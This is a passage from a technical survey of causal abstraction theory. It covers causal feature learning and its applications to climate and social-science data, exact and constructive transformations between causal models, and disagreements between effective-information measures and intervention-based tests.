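The first test of this method used simulated bar images in which random noise filled about 3% of the pixels. In the first round, almost 40% of the alterations failed to change the behaviour. After 20 rounds, only 6% failed, and the program had learned to add or remove horizontal bars while ignoring vertical ones. The early failures occurred even though the network had started from correct causal labels for natural images. It could still misclassify altered images unlike any it had seen, much as image classifiers can misclassify images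 after small, deliberately chosen changes to pixels.

The other visual task used handwritten digits, and the behaviour was whether a person saw a particular digit, such as a 7, in the image. Ten networks, one per digit, each altered 1,000 images per round, either to turn another digit into the target or to make the target unrecognisable. Five people labelled each of the 10,000 images, and the majority label was used. The alterations became more convincing over the rounds, but they also became larger, because turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes. The experiment tested the alteration procedure but not the theorem, because people had assigned the original labels by looking at the images, which left no hidden common cause to remove.

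If the effects of interventions are already known, an information measure can also find the causal partition. Simoes and colleagues modify the information bottleneck to use the outcome's distribution under interventions instead of its observed distribution. They prove that when the only objective is to maximize control over the outcome, and the number of summary states allowed equals the number of causal classes, the best solutions are exactly those that reproduce the causal partition. This is because merging micro-states makes the outcome less predictable only if their effects differ. If more states are allowed, some of the best solutions split causal classes unnecessarily.

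Jenna Kahn and Iman Wahle wrote CFL, a Python package that does the estimation and clustering. CFL's *What is Causal Feature Learning?* presents the resulting macro-states as a small set to use in testing causal hypotheses. This is the right way to read the output when the data are purely observational, because the software cannot run the experiments needed to test those hypotheses.

### When the effect is a micro-variable too

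The neuron in the bar example either fires or does not. In many studies the effect is as detailed as the cause, as when a researcher shows someone an image and records a whole population of neurons. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* extends CFL to such cases. Causes are grouped as before, and two outcomes y₁ and y₂ belong together if

P(y₁ | do(x)) = P(y₂ | do(x)) for every x.

In one simulation by the same researchers, a horizontal bar sets off a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar sets off a 30 Hz rhythm with probability 0.8. The recordings are long tables of numbers, but only four macro-states matter causally: pulse, rhythm, both and neither. Both bars are causes here, so the images also have four causal classes.

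On the effect side, requiring equal probabilities can have the odd result of separating outcomes that differ only in something the cause does not influence. Suppose each outcome also includes the toss of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, whatever the cause. Outcomes with heads are then more probable than otherwise identical outcomes with tails under every intervention, so the definition keeps them apart. It would merge them if the coin were fair.

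A system can also have causal descriptions at several levels. Eberhardt obtains a coarser one by deliberately merging some effects and then merging any causes that no longer differ in their effects. For a researcher who cares only about the pulse in the simulation, the vertical bar no longer matters and the four classes of image become two. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) argues that the choice of grouping should also depend on practical aims.

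### Finding El Niño in wind and temperature maps

The first test of CFL on real data used maps of the Pacific Ocean. During El Niño, the winds that normally push warm surface water westward weaken, and the eastern Pacific becomes unusually warm. La Niña is the opposite phase, with unusually cold water. Chalupka, Bischoff, Perona and Eberhardt tested whether CFL would identify both phases from the maps, without any record of when they had occurred.

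The data covered a band around the equator from 1979 to 2014 and included 13,140 maps of east–west wind and as many of sea-surface temperature. Each map was a 9 by 55 grid of values averaged over a week. The researchers matched each wind map with the temperature map for the same week and set the number of states to four for wind and four for temperature.

Estimating a probability distribution over whole temperature maps would have been very hard, so a neural network instead predicted the average temperature map for each wind map. A clustering algorithm then grouped wind maps with similar predictions into wind states. For each temperature map, the program measured the distance to its nearest neighbours among the temperature maps that had occurred with each wind state. Short distances indicate that such a map is common in that wind state. Clustering the temperature maps by these distances gave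 the temperature states. Because this version of CFL groups wind maps only by predicted average temperatures, it would merge two wind patterns that lead to the same averages with very different spreads.

The table shows how often each temperature state accompanied each wind state. The researchers named the states after seeing the results, and "cold" and "warm" refer to the waters off the American coast.

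| Wind state | Cold | El Niño | La Niña | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The El Niño state occurred only with unusually westerly winds at the equator, which agrees with the standard account. To check whether the names El Niño and La Niña fit the states, Chalupka and colleagues used the region of the Pacific whose temperature officially defines the two phases. About 75% of the maps in the El Niño state were more than 0.5 °C warmer than usual there, and about 25% were more than 1.5 °C warmer. In the La Niña state, about 85% were more than 0.5 °C colder than usual, and about half were more than 1.5 °C colder. Almost no maps in the other two states deviated by more than 1.5 °C.

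K-means, a standard algorithm, grouped the temperature maps by appearance alone and separated the two phases less well than CFL. It never did better than CFL, even with 16 groups. With more states, CFL mostly subdivided El Niño and La Niña rather than replacing them. So the relation to the wind seems to carry information that isn't obvious from the temperature maps alone.

In another check, they shuffled the weeks at random, which destroyed any connection between wind and temperature. As expected, each temperature state then had nearly the same probability under all four wind states. The probability of the first temperature state, for instance, stayed between 0.075 and 0.084. By CFL's definition, there was therefore only one wind state. But the temperature maps still fell into three or four states because some maps were more common than others, the same problem as with the biased coin.

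The study is good evidence that CFL can recover a pattern that scientists already consider important, but it is much weaker evidence about causes, because nobody intervened on the wind. The wind states are therefore observational classes, and some of the distinctions between them may reflect common causes. Sea temperature also affects the wind by changing air pressure, while the theorem covers only systems without feedback. The researchers suggest running the missing experiments in detailed climate models, by switching a simulated ocean from one wind state to another and seeing whether El Niño becomes more likely. But they also write that the theorem guarantees that wind patterns in one state have the same effect on temperature, which is too strong a claim when the system has feedback and the clustering is approximate.

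The dataset also has fewer independent observations than its number of maps suggests. A new weekly average starts each day, so neighbouring maps overlap and are almost identical. El Niño returns every three to seven years, so 36 years of data contain only about five to twelve episodes.

### Job training, newspapers and redlining

In 2025, Huang and colleagues applied CFL to the social sciences, where outcomes such as income are continuous. They first divide the outcome into intervals, or bins, and then group two micro-states together if both give the same probability for every bin. They show that the Causal Coarsening Theorem also holds for groups defined this way. The groups depend on how the bins are chosen, because CFL ignores differences within a bin. For example, if two training courses give people the same chance of landing in each income bin, CFL treats the courses as the same, even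 if one leads to much higher salaries within the top bin.

Huang and colleagues' first dataset comes from the National Supported Work programme, which randomly assigned job training in the United States. Each micro-state combined a person's age, years of education and whether they had received training, and the outcome was their change in income. With two clusters, one consisted mainly of younger people who had received training and the other mainly of older people who had not. But many people under 20 who had not received training were in the same cluster as those who had, which Huang and colleagues interpret as a sign that training made little difference at that age.

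An ordinary regression supports this interpretation. Among participants of average age or below, the estimated effect of training on income was about −$410, with a standard error of $742, so there is no clear effect. Among older participants, the estimated effect was about +$2,480, which is $2,889 higher, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01).

The regression is stronger evidence than the clusters. K-means must produce the number of clusters that the analyst requests, so a treated and an untreated person may share a cluster just because the analyst requested too few. Also, only the training was randomly assigned, so the clusters may show that its effect varies with age, but not what would happen if someone's age or education were different. Huang and colleagues note that when treatment is not randomly assigned, differences in who receives it can look like differences in how well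 it works.

They also tested whether binning would change the clusters. With four clusters, the original analysis had found a group made up entirely of untreated people. The researchers repeated it with 13 different numbers of bins, from 10 to 435, and the group reappeared only twice, at 218 and 435 bins. They conclude that finer bins make the group more likely to reappear, but two reappearances are weak evidence for that. A macro-state whose appearance depends on the number of bins and the algorithm's random choices is also a doubtful candidate for a real cause.

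The second dataset comes from an experiment in which 3,347 people received a free subscription to either the *Washington Post* or the more conservative *Washington Times*, or no subscription. The outcome was an index of political attitudes, where higher values meant more conservative views. Huang and colleagues replaced the participants' background characteristics, such as age, gender and voting history, with 3 to 12 clusters and estimated the effects of the newspapers again. The estimates ranged from −0.065 to −0.074 for the *Post* and from −0.002 to +0.011 for the *Times*.

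They read this as each newspaper moving its readers towards its own side, but none of the estimates differs significantly from zero. The estimates for the *Post* stayed close to the original study's, which suggests that a few clusters can replace many background variables without much loss. But a randomised experiment is an easy test of this, because random assignment already balances the background characteristics on average.

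Their third example studies historic redlining, the practice of marking neighbourhoods as bad mortgage risks, and has no random treatment. It compares 487 census tracts where a measure of historic redlining rose between 2010 and 2020 with similar tracts where it did not. Matching made the two groups alike in nine measured characteristics, but they may still differ in unmeasured ones. The estimated effects on poverty and house prices were not significant, and CFL did not separate tracts by whether redlining had increased. CFL should produce this result if redlining had no effect, but it would also do so if the effect were too small to detect.

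### How equal do equal effects have to be?

All these applications replace the exact equality in CFL's definition with a judgement that two estimates are close. This is unavoidable, but closeness does not always divide micro-states into separate groups. Exact equality does, because if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. Suppose three micro-states have effects of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and an analyst merges those that differ by less than 0.03. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. The data do not determine where the boundary should go, so its position depends on the clustering algorithm.

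This matters most when effects vary smoothly. If a drug's effect rises steadily with the dose, every dose has its own causal class, so the causal partition groups no doses together. Clustering will still return four dose levels if an analyst asks for four. Those levels may be a useful summary, but the breaks between them would depend more on the algorithm than on the drug. CFL assumes a finite number of macro-states, which suits systems whose effects change in steps.

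Huang and colleagues prove that approximate groupings exist much more widely than exact ones. Their proof uses a result from graph theory that requires that no large block of causes and outcomes has links much stronger or weaker than average. The causes and outcomes can then be divided into groups so that, for nearly all pairs of groups, the average link between any sizeable parts of the two is close to the average for the whole pair. But a single micro-state can still differ greatly from the rest of its group, so a doctor who chose one particular way of raising cholesterol would have no guarantee about its effect. The result is also about conditional probabilities, which match the effects of interventions only if there is no confounding.

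CFL also handles only one detailed cause and one detailed effect at a time. A model in which several macro-variables influence one another needs a condition that covers the whole set of interventions, including those that set two or more variables at once.

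## When does one causal model exactly transform into another?

A central bank might raise interest rates in the same month that a government caps rents. To predict the combined effect, an economist needs a model that covers both interventions. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein and colleagues define when such a model agrees with a more detailed one.

### Two maps and a square

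Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions. In one of the paper's examples, a room has two light bulbs and a window. Nobody can reach the light switch, but people can take out the bulbs. The allowed interventions are removing bulb 1, removing bulb 2, removing both, and doing nothing, which is the *null intervention*.

The interventions also have an order. Intervention i comes before j if j sets all the variables that i sets, to the same values, and possibly others. Removing bulb 1 comes before removing both, because someone who has removed bulb 1 can then remove bulb 2 without putting bulb 1 back.

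A high-level model H is an *exact transformation* of a low-level model L if there are two suitable maps between them:

- τ turns each state of L into a state of H.
- ω turns each allowed intervention on L into an allowed intervention on H. It must be surjective, so that there is at least one low-level way to carry out every allowed high-level intervention. It must also preserve order: if i comes before j, then ω(i) comes before ω(j) or is the same intervention.

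For every allowed intervention i on L, the maps must satisfy

τ(P_L(state | do(i))) = P_H(state | do(ω(i))).

The left side is the distribution of low-level states after the intervention, coarse-grained by τ. The right side is the high-level model's distribution after the matching intervention.

We can picture this condition as a square. The top corners are the low-level system without (left) and with (right) an intervention, and the bottom corners are their high-level counterparts. Moving right means intervening, and moving down means coarse-graining. The square commutes if both routes from the top left to the bottom right lead to the same probabilities. For a heated gas, we can change the motion of every particle and then compute the new temperature and pressure, or we can compute the original temperature and pressure and then use the high-level model to predict the effect of heating.

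Preserving order adds a second square to the right of the first, to cover further interventions made on top of earlier ones. Rubenstein and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. Suppose X₁ is always 1, X₂ varies, and the high-level model contains only their sum. Setting X₂ to 0 makes the sum 1, and setting X₁ to 0 as well makes it 0. The second intervention adds to the first in the low-level model, but the corresponding high-level interventions, "set the sum to 1" and "set the sum to 0", conflict, so someone would have to undo one before doing the other. All the probabilities match, but the high-level model is wrong about which interventions people can combine.

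Without the order condition, ω could map the null intervention to a real one. For example, if X₂ always equals −X₁, the sum is 0 when nobody intervenes, so ω could map "leave the system alone" to "hold the sum at 0" and the probabilities would still match.

### An intervention that passes and one that fails

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of two fertilisers, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the yields of two crops:

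Y₁ = 2X₁ + X₂ + V₁

Y₂ = X₁ + 2X₂ + V₂.

V₁ and V₂ are outside influences such as the weather, and other outside influences determine X₁ and X₂. The high-level model contains only the average amount of fertiliser, X̄, and the average yield, Ȳ. Adding the two equations and halving gives

Ȳ = 3X̄ + V̄.

Setting X₁ to 4 and X₂ to 0 passes the test. The yields are 8 + V₁ and 4 + V₂, which average 6 + V̄. The matching high-level intervention sets X̄ to 2, and the high-level equation also gives 6 + V̄. Setting X₁ to 1 and X₂ to 3 gives yields of 5 + V₁ and 7 + V₂, which have the same average.

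Setting X₁ to 4 and leaving X₂ alone matches no intervention in the macro-model. X̄ still varies because X₂ does, so this can't match an intervention that holds X̄ constant. It can't match the null intervention either, because fixing X₁ changes the distribution of X̄. The transformation is exact only if the allowed interventions exclude this one.

The averages work because each fertiliser adds the same total, 3, to the two yields. With n causes, m effects and a total of a for each cause, the coefficient of X̄ is an/m. (Rubenstein and colleagues print a/m, which would give 1.5 here. Beckers and Halpern give the correct figure.) If the second equation were Y₂ = X₁ + 3X₂ + V₂, the totals would be 3 and 4. Four units of the first fertiliser alone would then give an average yield of 6 + V̄, and four of the second alone would give 8 + V̄, although X̄ is 2 both times. Total cholesterol has the same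 problem. If people could set the two fertilisers only to equal amounts, an exact transformation would still exist, and its coefficient would be 3.5.

Setting X₁ alone leaves the equation linking Ȳ to X̄ intact, but the high-level model has no matching intervention, because its interventions replace an equation with a constant. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to "soft" interventions, which can replace one equation with another. In one example, a low-level circuit adds two bits and stores the answer as two binary digits, while the high-level model stores it as a number, Y₁ + Y₂. Fixing the last digit at 1 changes the high-level equation to 2Y₁Y₂ + 1, so the number still depends on the bits, with 0 + 0 giving 1 and 1 + 1 giving 3.

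### Three ways to simplify a model

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common simplifications can be exact. One is averaging groups of variables, and another is dropping variables. A modeller can always drop a variable that affects nothing else in the model. In a model without causal cycles, it is also safe to drop a variable that no allowed intervention touches. For example, if a drug lowers blood pressure, which lowers the risk of stroke, and nobody intervenes on blood pressure directly, the modeller can link the drug straight to stroke by substituting the equation for blood pressure into the equation for stroke. If the dropped variable affects two others, their outside influences become correlated, so the definition has to allow for such correlations.

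The remaining simplification replaces a process in time by its equilibrium. Suppose two quantities affect each other at each step:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ + 3

yₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ.

Wherever they start, they settle at x = 4 and y = 2. The map τ sends the whole history to these final values, and the high-level model has no time in it:

x = 0.5y + 3

y = 0.5x.

If someone holds x at 10 throughout, y settles at 5 in the low-level model, and the high-level model also gives 5. The general result covers linear processes in which the outside influences stay constant and each step shrinks the distance between any two states. It helps explain causal models with cycles. Here, the cycle summarises a process in which every cause comes before its effect, so x doesn't have to come both before and after y, as it would if each equation represented a step in time.

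This result also depends on the allowed interventions. Repeatedly switching x between 0 and 10 would stop the process from settling, and the equilibrium model has no matching intervention.

If model B is an exact transformation of model A, and model C is an exact transformation of B, then C is also an exact transformation of A. A modeller can therefore drop some variables, average others, and check each step separately.

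### When convenient probabilities hide the differences

Beckers and Halpern argue that the definition is too permissive, because two models with nothing in common can be exact transformations of each other. For example, suppose that in a model of a kettle and a model of an election, the outside influences have one setting with probability 1, so that the kettle always boils and the incumbent always wins. Suppose also that only the null intervention is allowed. If τ maps every state of the kettle to "the incumbent wins", the probabilities match, and a similar map works in the other direction. The models' equations don't affect this result because they matter only for cases that never occur.

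Probabilities can also hide a causal link even when many interventions are allowed. For example, a hall lamp might have a switch at each end of the hall and be on when exactly one switch is up. The low-level model contains the near switch and the lamp, and treats the far switch as an outside influence that is up half the time. The lamp is then on with probability 1/2, however the near switch is set. In a second model, the near switch is not connected to the lamp, which comes on at random half the time. This model gives the same probabilities as the first under every intervention on the near switch, the lamp or both, so it is an exact transformation of the first. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a similar case, in which rearranging equally probable values removes a causal link without violating the definition.

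Beckers and Halpern's first remedy is the *uniform transformation*. It keeps the equations of both models fixed and requires that, for every distribution over the low-level outside influences, some distribution over the high-level ones makes the transformation exact. The disconnected lamp fails this test. If the far switch is always down, the real lamp follows the near switch, and no distribution over the high-level influences makes a disconnected lamp do so.

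They prove that this requirement is equivalent to a condition on individual cases. There must be a map τ_U from low-level to high-level outside influences such that, for every setting u and every allowed intervention i,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)),

where L(u, i) is the state that L reaches under u and i. The two routes around the square must now agree in each case, not just on average.

An experimenter who could set the far switch would also notice the difference between the two lamps. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat every variable as one that could be set, and say that this problem therefore does not arise in their version of the theory.

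### Deriving the interventions from the states

Uniform transformations can still relate models with different causal structures, because the modeller chooses ω freely. In one example from Beckers and Halpern, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are unconnected in the second. The allowed interventions on the first model set X₁, and those on the second set both variables to the same value. Under any of these interventions, X₁ and X₂ end up equal in both models. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω matches "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

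Another example adds a variable X\* to the high-level model, which makes it more detailed than the low-level model even though it is supposed to be coarser. When X\* is 1, the other equations are the same as in the low-level model, and when it is 0 they can be anything. The map τ always gives X\* the value 1, so the arbitrary equations are never tested.

Their next notion, *τ-abstraction*, rules out both examples. It requires τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state has a low-level counterpart, and it derives ω from τ. A low-level intervention is compatible with every low-level state in which the variables it sets have the values it assigns. Applying τ to these states gives a set of high-level states. If this is exactly the set compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that one. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no match. A low-level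 intervention never has more than one match, so the modeller has no choice in defining ω.

Beckers and Halpern illustrate their definitions with a vote on a proposition. There are 99 voters, and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the individual votes with the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33, and the overall total with the result. Setting all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them to yes, matches the high-level intervention that sets the group's total to 20. Setting only the third voter's vote to yes has no match, because it limits the group's total to the range 1 to 33 and no high-level intervention does that.

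### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction may still allow only a few interventions. A *strong* τ-abstraction also requires that every possible high-level intervention have a low-level match, and that the case-by-case equation hold for every low-level intervention that has a match. Beckers and Halpern give three examples of models that fail these requirements but are still useful.

One example uses a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Setting the first count to 5,000, for instance, forces the second to be at least 2,500. An intervention can therefore set both counts together, but it can't set either one without restricting the other.

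Another example describes a falling object by its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh, instead of its mass m, speed v and height h. If someone fixes the mass, every combination of energies is still possible for some speed and height, so the matching rule treats fixing the mass as no intervention on the energies. But changing the mass while speed and height stay the same changes both energies. This contradicts the rule, so the abstraction is not strong. It is a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set mass, speed and height together or leave all three alone.

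The last example has three unconnected binary variables and two high-level ones, "X₁ or X₃" and "X₂ or X₃". Every high-level intervention matches a low-level one. But setting X₃ to 0 leaves all four high-level states possible, so the rule again treats it as doing nothing, even though it raises the probability that both high-level variables are 0.

In each of the three examples, two high-level variables depend on some of the same low-level variables (the shared pixels, the mass and X₃, respectively). A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction without such sharing. It divides the low-level variables into separate blocks and computes each high-level variable from its own block alone, with an optional extra block of variables to ignore. Beckers and Halpern expect this kind to be the most common in practice. The voting model becomes a constructive abstraction once the allowed interventions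 include setting a whole group's votes.

The voting model also shows that group totals in a constructive abstraction can be consistent causal variables even if the groups aren't natural ones. Beckers and Halpern suggest groups such as young single people, whose members respond to the advertisements in the same way. Lorenz and Tull verify the abstraction without this assumption. Any division of the 99 voters into three groups would pass, because the outcome of the vote depends only on the sum of the group totals and the high-level model can include every voter's outside influences.

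If the amounts can be any real numbers, the definition of a strong abstraction, taken literally, also excludes the fertiliser example, even though it is an instance of a model that Beckers and Halpern classify as constructive. Fixing X₁ at 4 leaves every value of X̄ possible, so it counts as doing nothing under the matching rule. But it changes X̄, just as fixing the mass changes the energies. Lorenz and Tull's version of constructive abstraction avoids the problem by checking only interventions that set whole blocks.

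### Is every strong abstraction constructive?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong τ-abstraction is constructive, perhaps under "a few minor technical conditions" that they did not specify. If they were right, a high-level model that lets us set every variable freely would have to give each one its own block of low-level variables.

John Wentworth disputed the conjecture in *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, a review discussed on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. His original counterexample was a fluid, which physicists can describe by its density at each place. The fluid's particles move around, so no fixed block of them corresponds to a place. Wentworth later withdrew this example because it turned out not to be a τ-abstraction. A commenter who worked with Eberhardt had faced similar trouble, because every counterexample they tried either was not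 strong or contained a causal cycle.

Wentworth's replacement scrambles the variables. A small version has two binary causes, X₁ and X₂, and a binary switch σ. When σ is 0, Y₁ copies X₁ and Y₂ copies X₂. When σ is 1, Y₁ copies X₂ and Y₂ copies X₁. The high-level model keeps X₁ and X₂ but has no switch, and its other two variables are Z₁, which always copies X₁, and Z₂, which always copies X₂. The map τ undoes the scrambling:

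| Switch σ | Z₁ is read from | Z₂ is read from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Y₁ | Y₂ |
| 1 | Y₂ | Y₁ |

This small version meets the definition of a strong abstraction. Fixing σ at 0 and setting Y₁ matches setting Z₁ alone. Fixing only σ matches the null intervention and leaves Z₁ and Z₂ unchanged. Setting Y₁ without fixing σ has no match, because Y₁ could then correspond to either Z₁ or Z₂.

It is not constructive, however, because Z₁ and Z₂ both depend on σ. A different τ would not help. Z₁ and Z₂ must both respond to changes in other blocks, and the only low-level variables that respond to anything are Y₁ and Y₂, so the blocks for Z₁ and Z₂ would each need one of them. But Y₁ and Y₂ each copy X₁ in some cases and X₂ in others, so neither can always follow the same cause.

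The example works only if Y₁ and Y₂ have no random influences of their own. If they did, fixing σ could change which of these influences reached Z₁, even though it would still count as doing nothing under the matching rule.

The conjecture is therefore false unless its unspecified technical conditions exclude switches like σ. Englberger and Dhami (2025) say they have counterexamples in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, but Lorenz and Tull still treated the question as open in 2026.

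Englberger and Dhami's examples do not refute the original conjecture. Their concepts correspond to directions in a space, as researchers often suppose concepts in neural networks do. Suppose the low-level variables are N₁ and N₂, and the concepts are A = N₁ + N₂ and B = N₁ − N₂. Beckers and Halpern allow only interventions that fix variables at constants. Fixing both variables fixes both concepts, while fixing only one variable fixes neither concept. No such intervention sets A alone, so the abstraction is not strong in their sense. Another example has three concepts in a two-dimensional space. The values of two concepts determine the third, so no intervention can set all three independently.

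Lorenz and Tull allow more general low-level interventions, such as changing N₁ and N₂ by equal amounts so that A changes and B does not. Their notion of strong abstraction can therefore include concepts that share low-level variables. They add that if low-level interventions could only fix variables at constants, a strong abstraction in their sense would require separate blocks. The switch example seems to contradict this too, since it needs only such interventions.

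### Where the causal partition fits

The causal partition merges values of a single variable instead of combining several variables into one. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) shows, for example, that merging levels of a treatment is a constructive abstraction only if the merged levels lead to the same outcome under every setting of the outside influences. Two doses could be merged only if they had the same result for every combination of a patient's genes and habits.

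Causal feature learning requires only that the probabilities match, not the results in individual cases. Without confounding, this is enough for an exact transformation, because all the states in a class then have the same effect distribution whether they occur naturally or someone sets them. The high-level model can therefore use that distribution in both situations.

With confounding, it may not be enough. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients when an experimenter assigns them, but one works only for people with a certain gene and the other only for people without it. The causal partition merges them into "a drug" because their cure rates are equal. Now suppose doctors test every patient for the gene and prescribe the right drug, so every patient gets a drug and recovers. A high-level model would have to give a recovery rate of 100% when nobody intervenes and 50% under do(a drug).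 No structural causal model can do this, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing.

The case-by-case condition prevents this by not merging the two drugs. The causal partition is therefore a special case of exact transformation when there is no confounding, or when the merged states also agree case by case.

Englberger and Dhami also suggest a different rule, which merges two values of an effect if the cause never changes their relative frequency. The biased coin from the earlier example then no longer splits otherwise identical outcomes, because the ratio of heads to tails is the same whatever the cause.

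## Where do the information score and the intervention test disagree?

The two families of theories agree on the four-state example, but they can disagree when states have similar rather than identical effects. In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that macro-variables in the account from *When the map is better than the territory* can allow very ambiguous interventions. They also object that coarse-graining a system and then skipping time steps can give a different result from skipping the steps first. A small change to the four-state example produces both problems.

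### A high score for an ambiguous grouping

Suppose state 3 now has a 30% chance of moving to state 4, and the other states behave as before:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The average row has an entropy of 1.971 bits, and the mean entropy of the four rows is 1.260 bits, so effective information (EI) is 0.711 bits at the micro level.

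States 1 and 2 still have identical rows. Merging them is consistent because the next step does not depend on which of the two realises the macro-state. This grouping has an EI of 0.716 bits and is the only one that passes the intervention test, apart from the useless one that puts all four states together.

We can also merge state 3 with them. The chance of moving to state 4 is 0 from states 1 and 2 and 30% from state 3, so the coarse matrix contains the average, 10%. The average of its two rows is 0.45 and 0.55, with an entropy of 0.9928 bits. The mean entropy of the rows is 0.2345 bits, so EI is 0.758 bits, higher than for the consistent grouping.

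| Grouping | EI (bits) | Chance that a merged state moves to state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 0.711 | no merged states |
| {1,2}, {3}, {4} | 0.716 | 0 from both |
| {1,3}, {2}, {4} | 0.758 | 0 from state 1, 30% from state 3 |
| {2,3}, {1}, {4} | 0.758 | 0 from state 2, 30% from state 3 |
| {1,2,3}, {4} | 0.758 | 0 from states 1 and 2, 30% from state 3 |

The last three groupings are practically tied, and all the groupings missing from the table score below 0.25 bits. Whichever of the three ranks first, a search for the highest EI selects an ambiguous macro-variable. If we divide each score by log₂ n, as *Causal Emergence 2.0* does, {1,2,3}, {4} scores clearly highest, at 0.76 against 0.45 for the consistent grouping. But the newer theory would not select it, because it first discards groupings that fail a consistency check.

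Someone who relies on the coarse model and sets the system to {1,2,3} will expect it to move to state 4 in 10% of trials. But none of the three states has a 10% chance of moving to state 4. If their equipment always produces state 1, the system will never make that move, and if it always produces state 3, the system will make it in 30% of trials.

### How averaging hides the ambiguity

Eberhardt and Lee trace both of their objections to the theory's averaging steps and to a uniform distribution that is not part of the system. The theory first averages over the micro-states inside each macro-state to define a macro-intervention, and then over the macro-states to compute EI. The first average hides the ambiguity. In the cholesterol example, it would give "set total cholesterol to medium" a 0.45 chance of heart disease, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8, although neither drug has that effect.

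The equal weights also depend on how finely someone describes the system. Suppose a modeller splits state 1 into ten states that behave identically. The merged group now has twelve members, only one of which can move to state 4, so the average falls from 10% to 2.5% even though the system hasn't changed. In a consistent grouping, the probabilities being averaged are equal, so the weights don't affect the average.

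Causal modellers often average over patients who respond differently, but this average is a problem because the variable is ambiguous. As a referee for Eberhardt and Lee points out in a published report, causal models assume that a cause's effect does not depend on how someone sets the cause, and an ambiguous variable violates this assumption.

Another referee was less convinced by the cholesterol example. If HDL and LDL have opposite effects, the referee argued, combining them should weaken the measured causal power, so maximising that power should rule out the combination. The calculation supports this argument. If the four combinations of HDL and LDL are equally likely inputs and heart disease is the output, EI is 0.210 bits for the four combinations and 0.012 bits for total cholesterol, so maximising EI rules out total cholesterol.

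Even then, maximising EI gives an inconsistent grouping. The grouping with the highest EI, 0.272 bits, merges people who are low in both kinds of cholesterol with people who are high in both, although their chances of heart disease are 0.4 and 0.3 respectively. EI does penalise merging states with different effects, because averaging two different predictions usually gives a less certain one. But a gain elsewhere can outweigh this penalty, whereas the intervention test requires states to be kept apart if their effects differ at all.

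How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. A doctor could probably accept a difference between 0.3 and 0.4, and many useful macro-variables are at least that ambiguous. The difference between 0 and 30% in the four-state system is harder to ignore, especially if state 4 is one that nobody can leave, like death or bankruptcy. A user can't tell from EI alone whether the difference is small or large.

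### Skipping time steps

Suppose the modified four-state system starts in {1,2,3}, and we want the probability that it is in {1,2,3} after two steps. If we coarse-grain the system first and then apply the coarse matrix twice, the chance of staying is 0.9 at each step, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If we compute two steps at the micro level and then coarse-grain the result, the probability is 0.9 from states 1 and 2 and 0.58 from state 3, which averages to 0.793.

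Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a survey of the field, write the requirement as an equation. If T is the micro-level transition matrix and C(T) is its coarse-grained version, then

C(T) × C(T) = C(T × T)

should hold, and for some groupings it does not.

The discrepancy comes from the uniform weights. Both researchers start with systems that are equally likely to be in state 1, 2 or 3. After one step, some systems in state 3 have left the group, but others have moved into state 3 from states 1 and 2. Among the systems that remain, 39.5% are in state 3, up from 33.3%. The chance of leaving at the second step is therefore 0.395 × 0.3, or about 11.9%. The coarse model still uses 10%, because it assumes an even mix at every step.

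The error grows with time. After ten steps, the coarse model gives a 35% chance that the system is still in the group, but the correct chance is 28% if the system started from an even mix. The consistent grouping has no such error. For example, the chance of going from {1,2} to state 4 in two steps is 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1, whether we coarse-grain before or after the two steps.

It matters in practice whether the order of grouping states and skipping time steps changes the result, because researchers rarely choose the time step for theoretical reasons. A brain scanner, for example, may take one image every two seconds because of its hardware. If the order changes the result, a laboratory that records every step and another that records only alternate steps can study the same system, use the same grouping and build coarse models that contradict each other.

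The same referee suggested a defence of Hoel, in which the theory describes a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs rather than a process that runs on its own. Someone who resets the system before every trial never has to predict two steps in a row. This would make the objection less important, but it would also limit the theory to what a mechanism can do, leaving out what a system does over time. The defence is also hard to reconcile with the 2013 paper, which groups time steps as well as states and compares the resulting scores.

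The two objections are related, but a grouping can fail one test and pass the other. Take three states with these transitions:

| From | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

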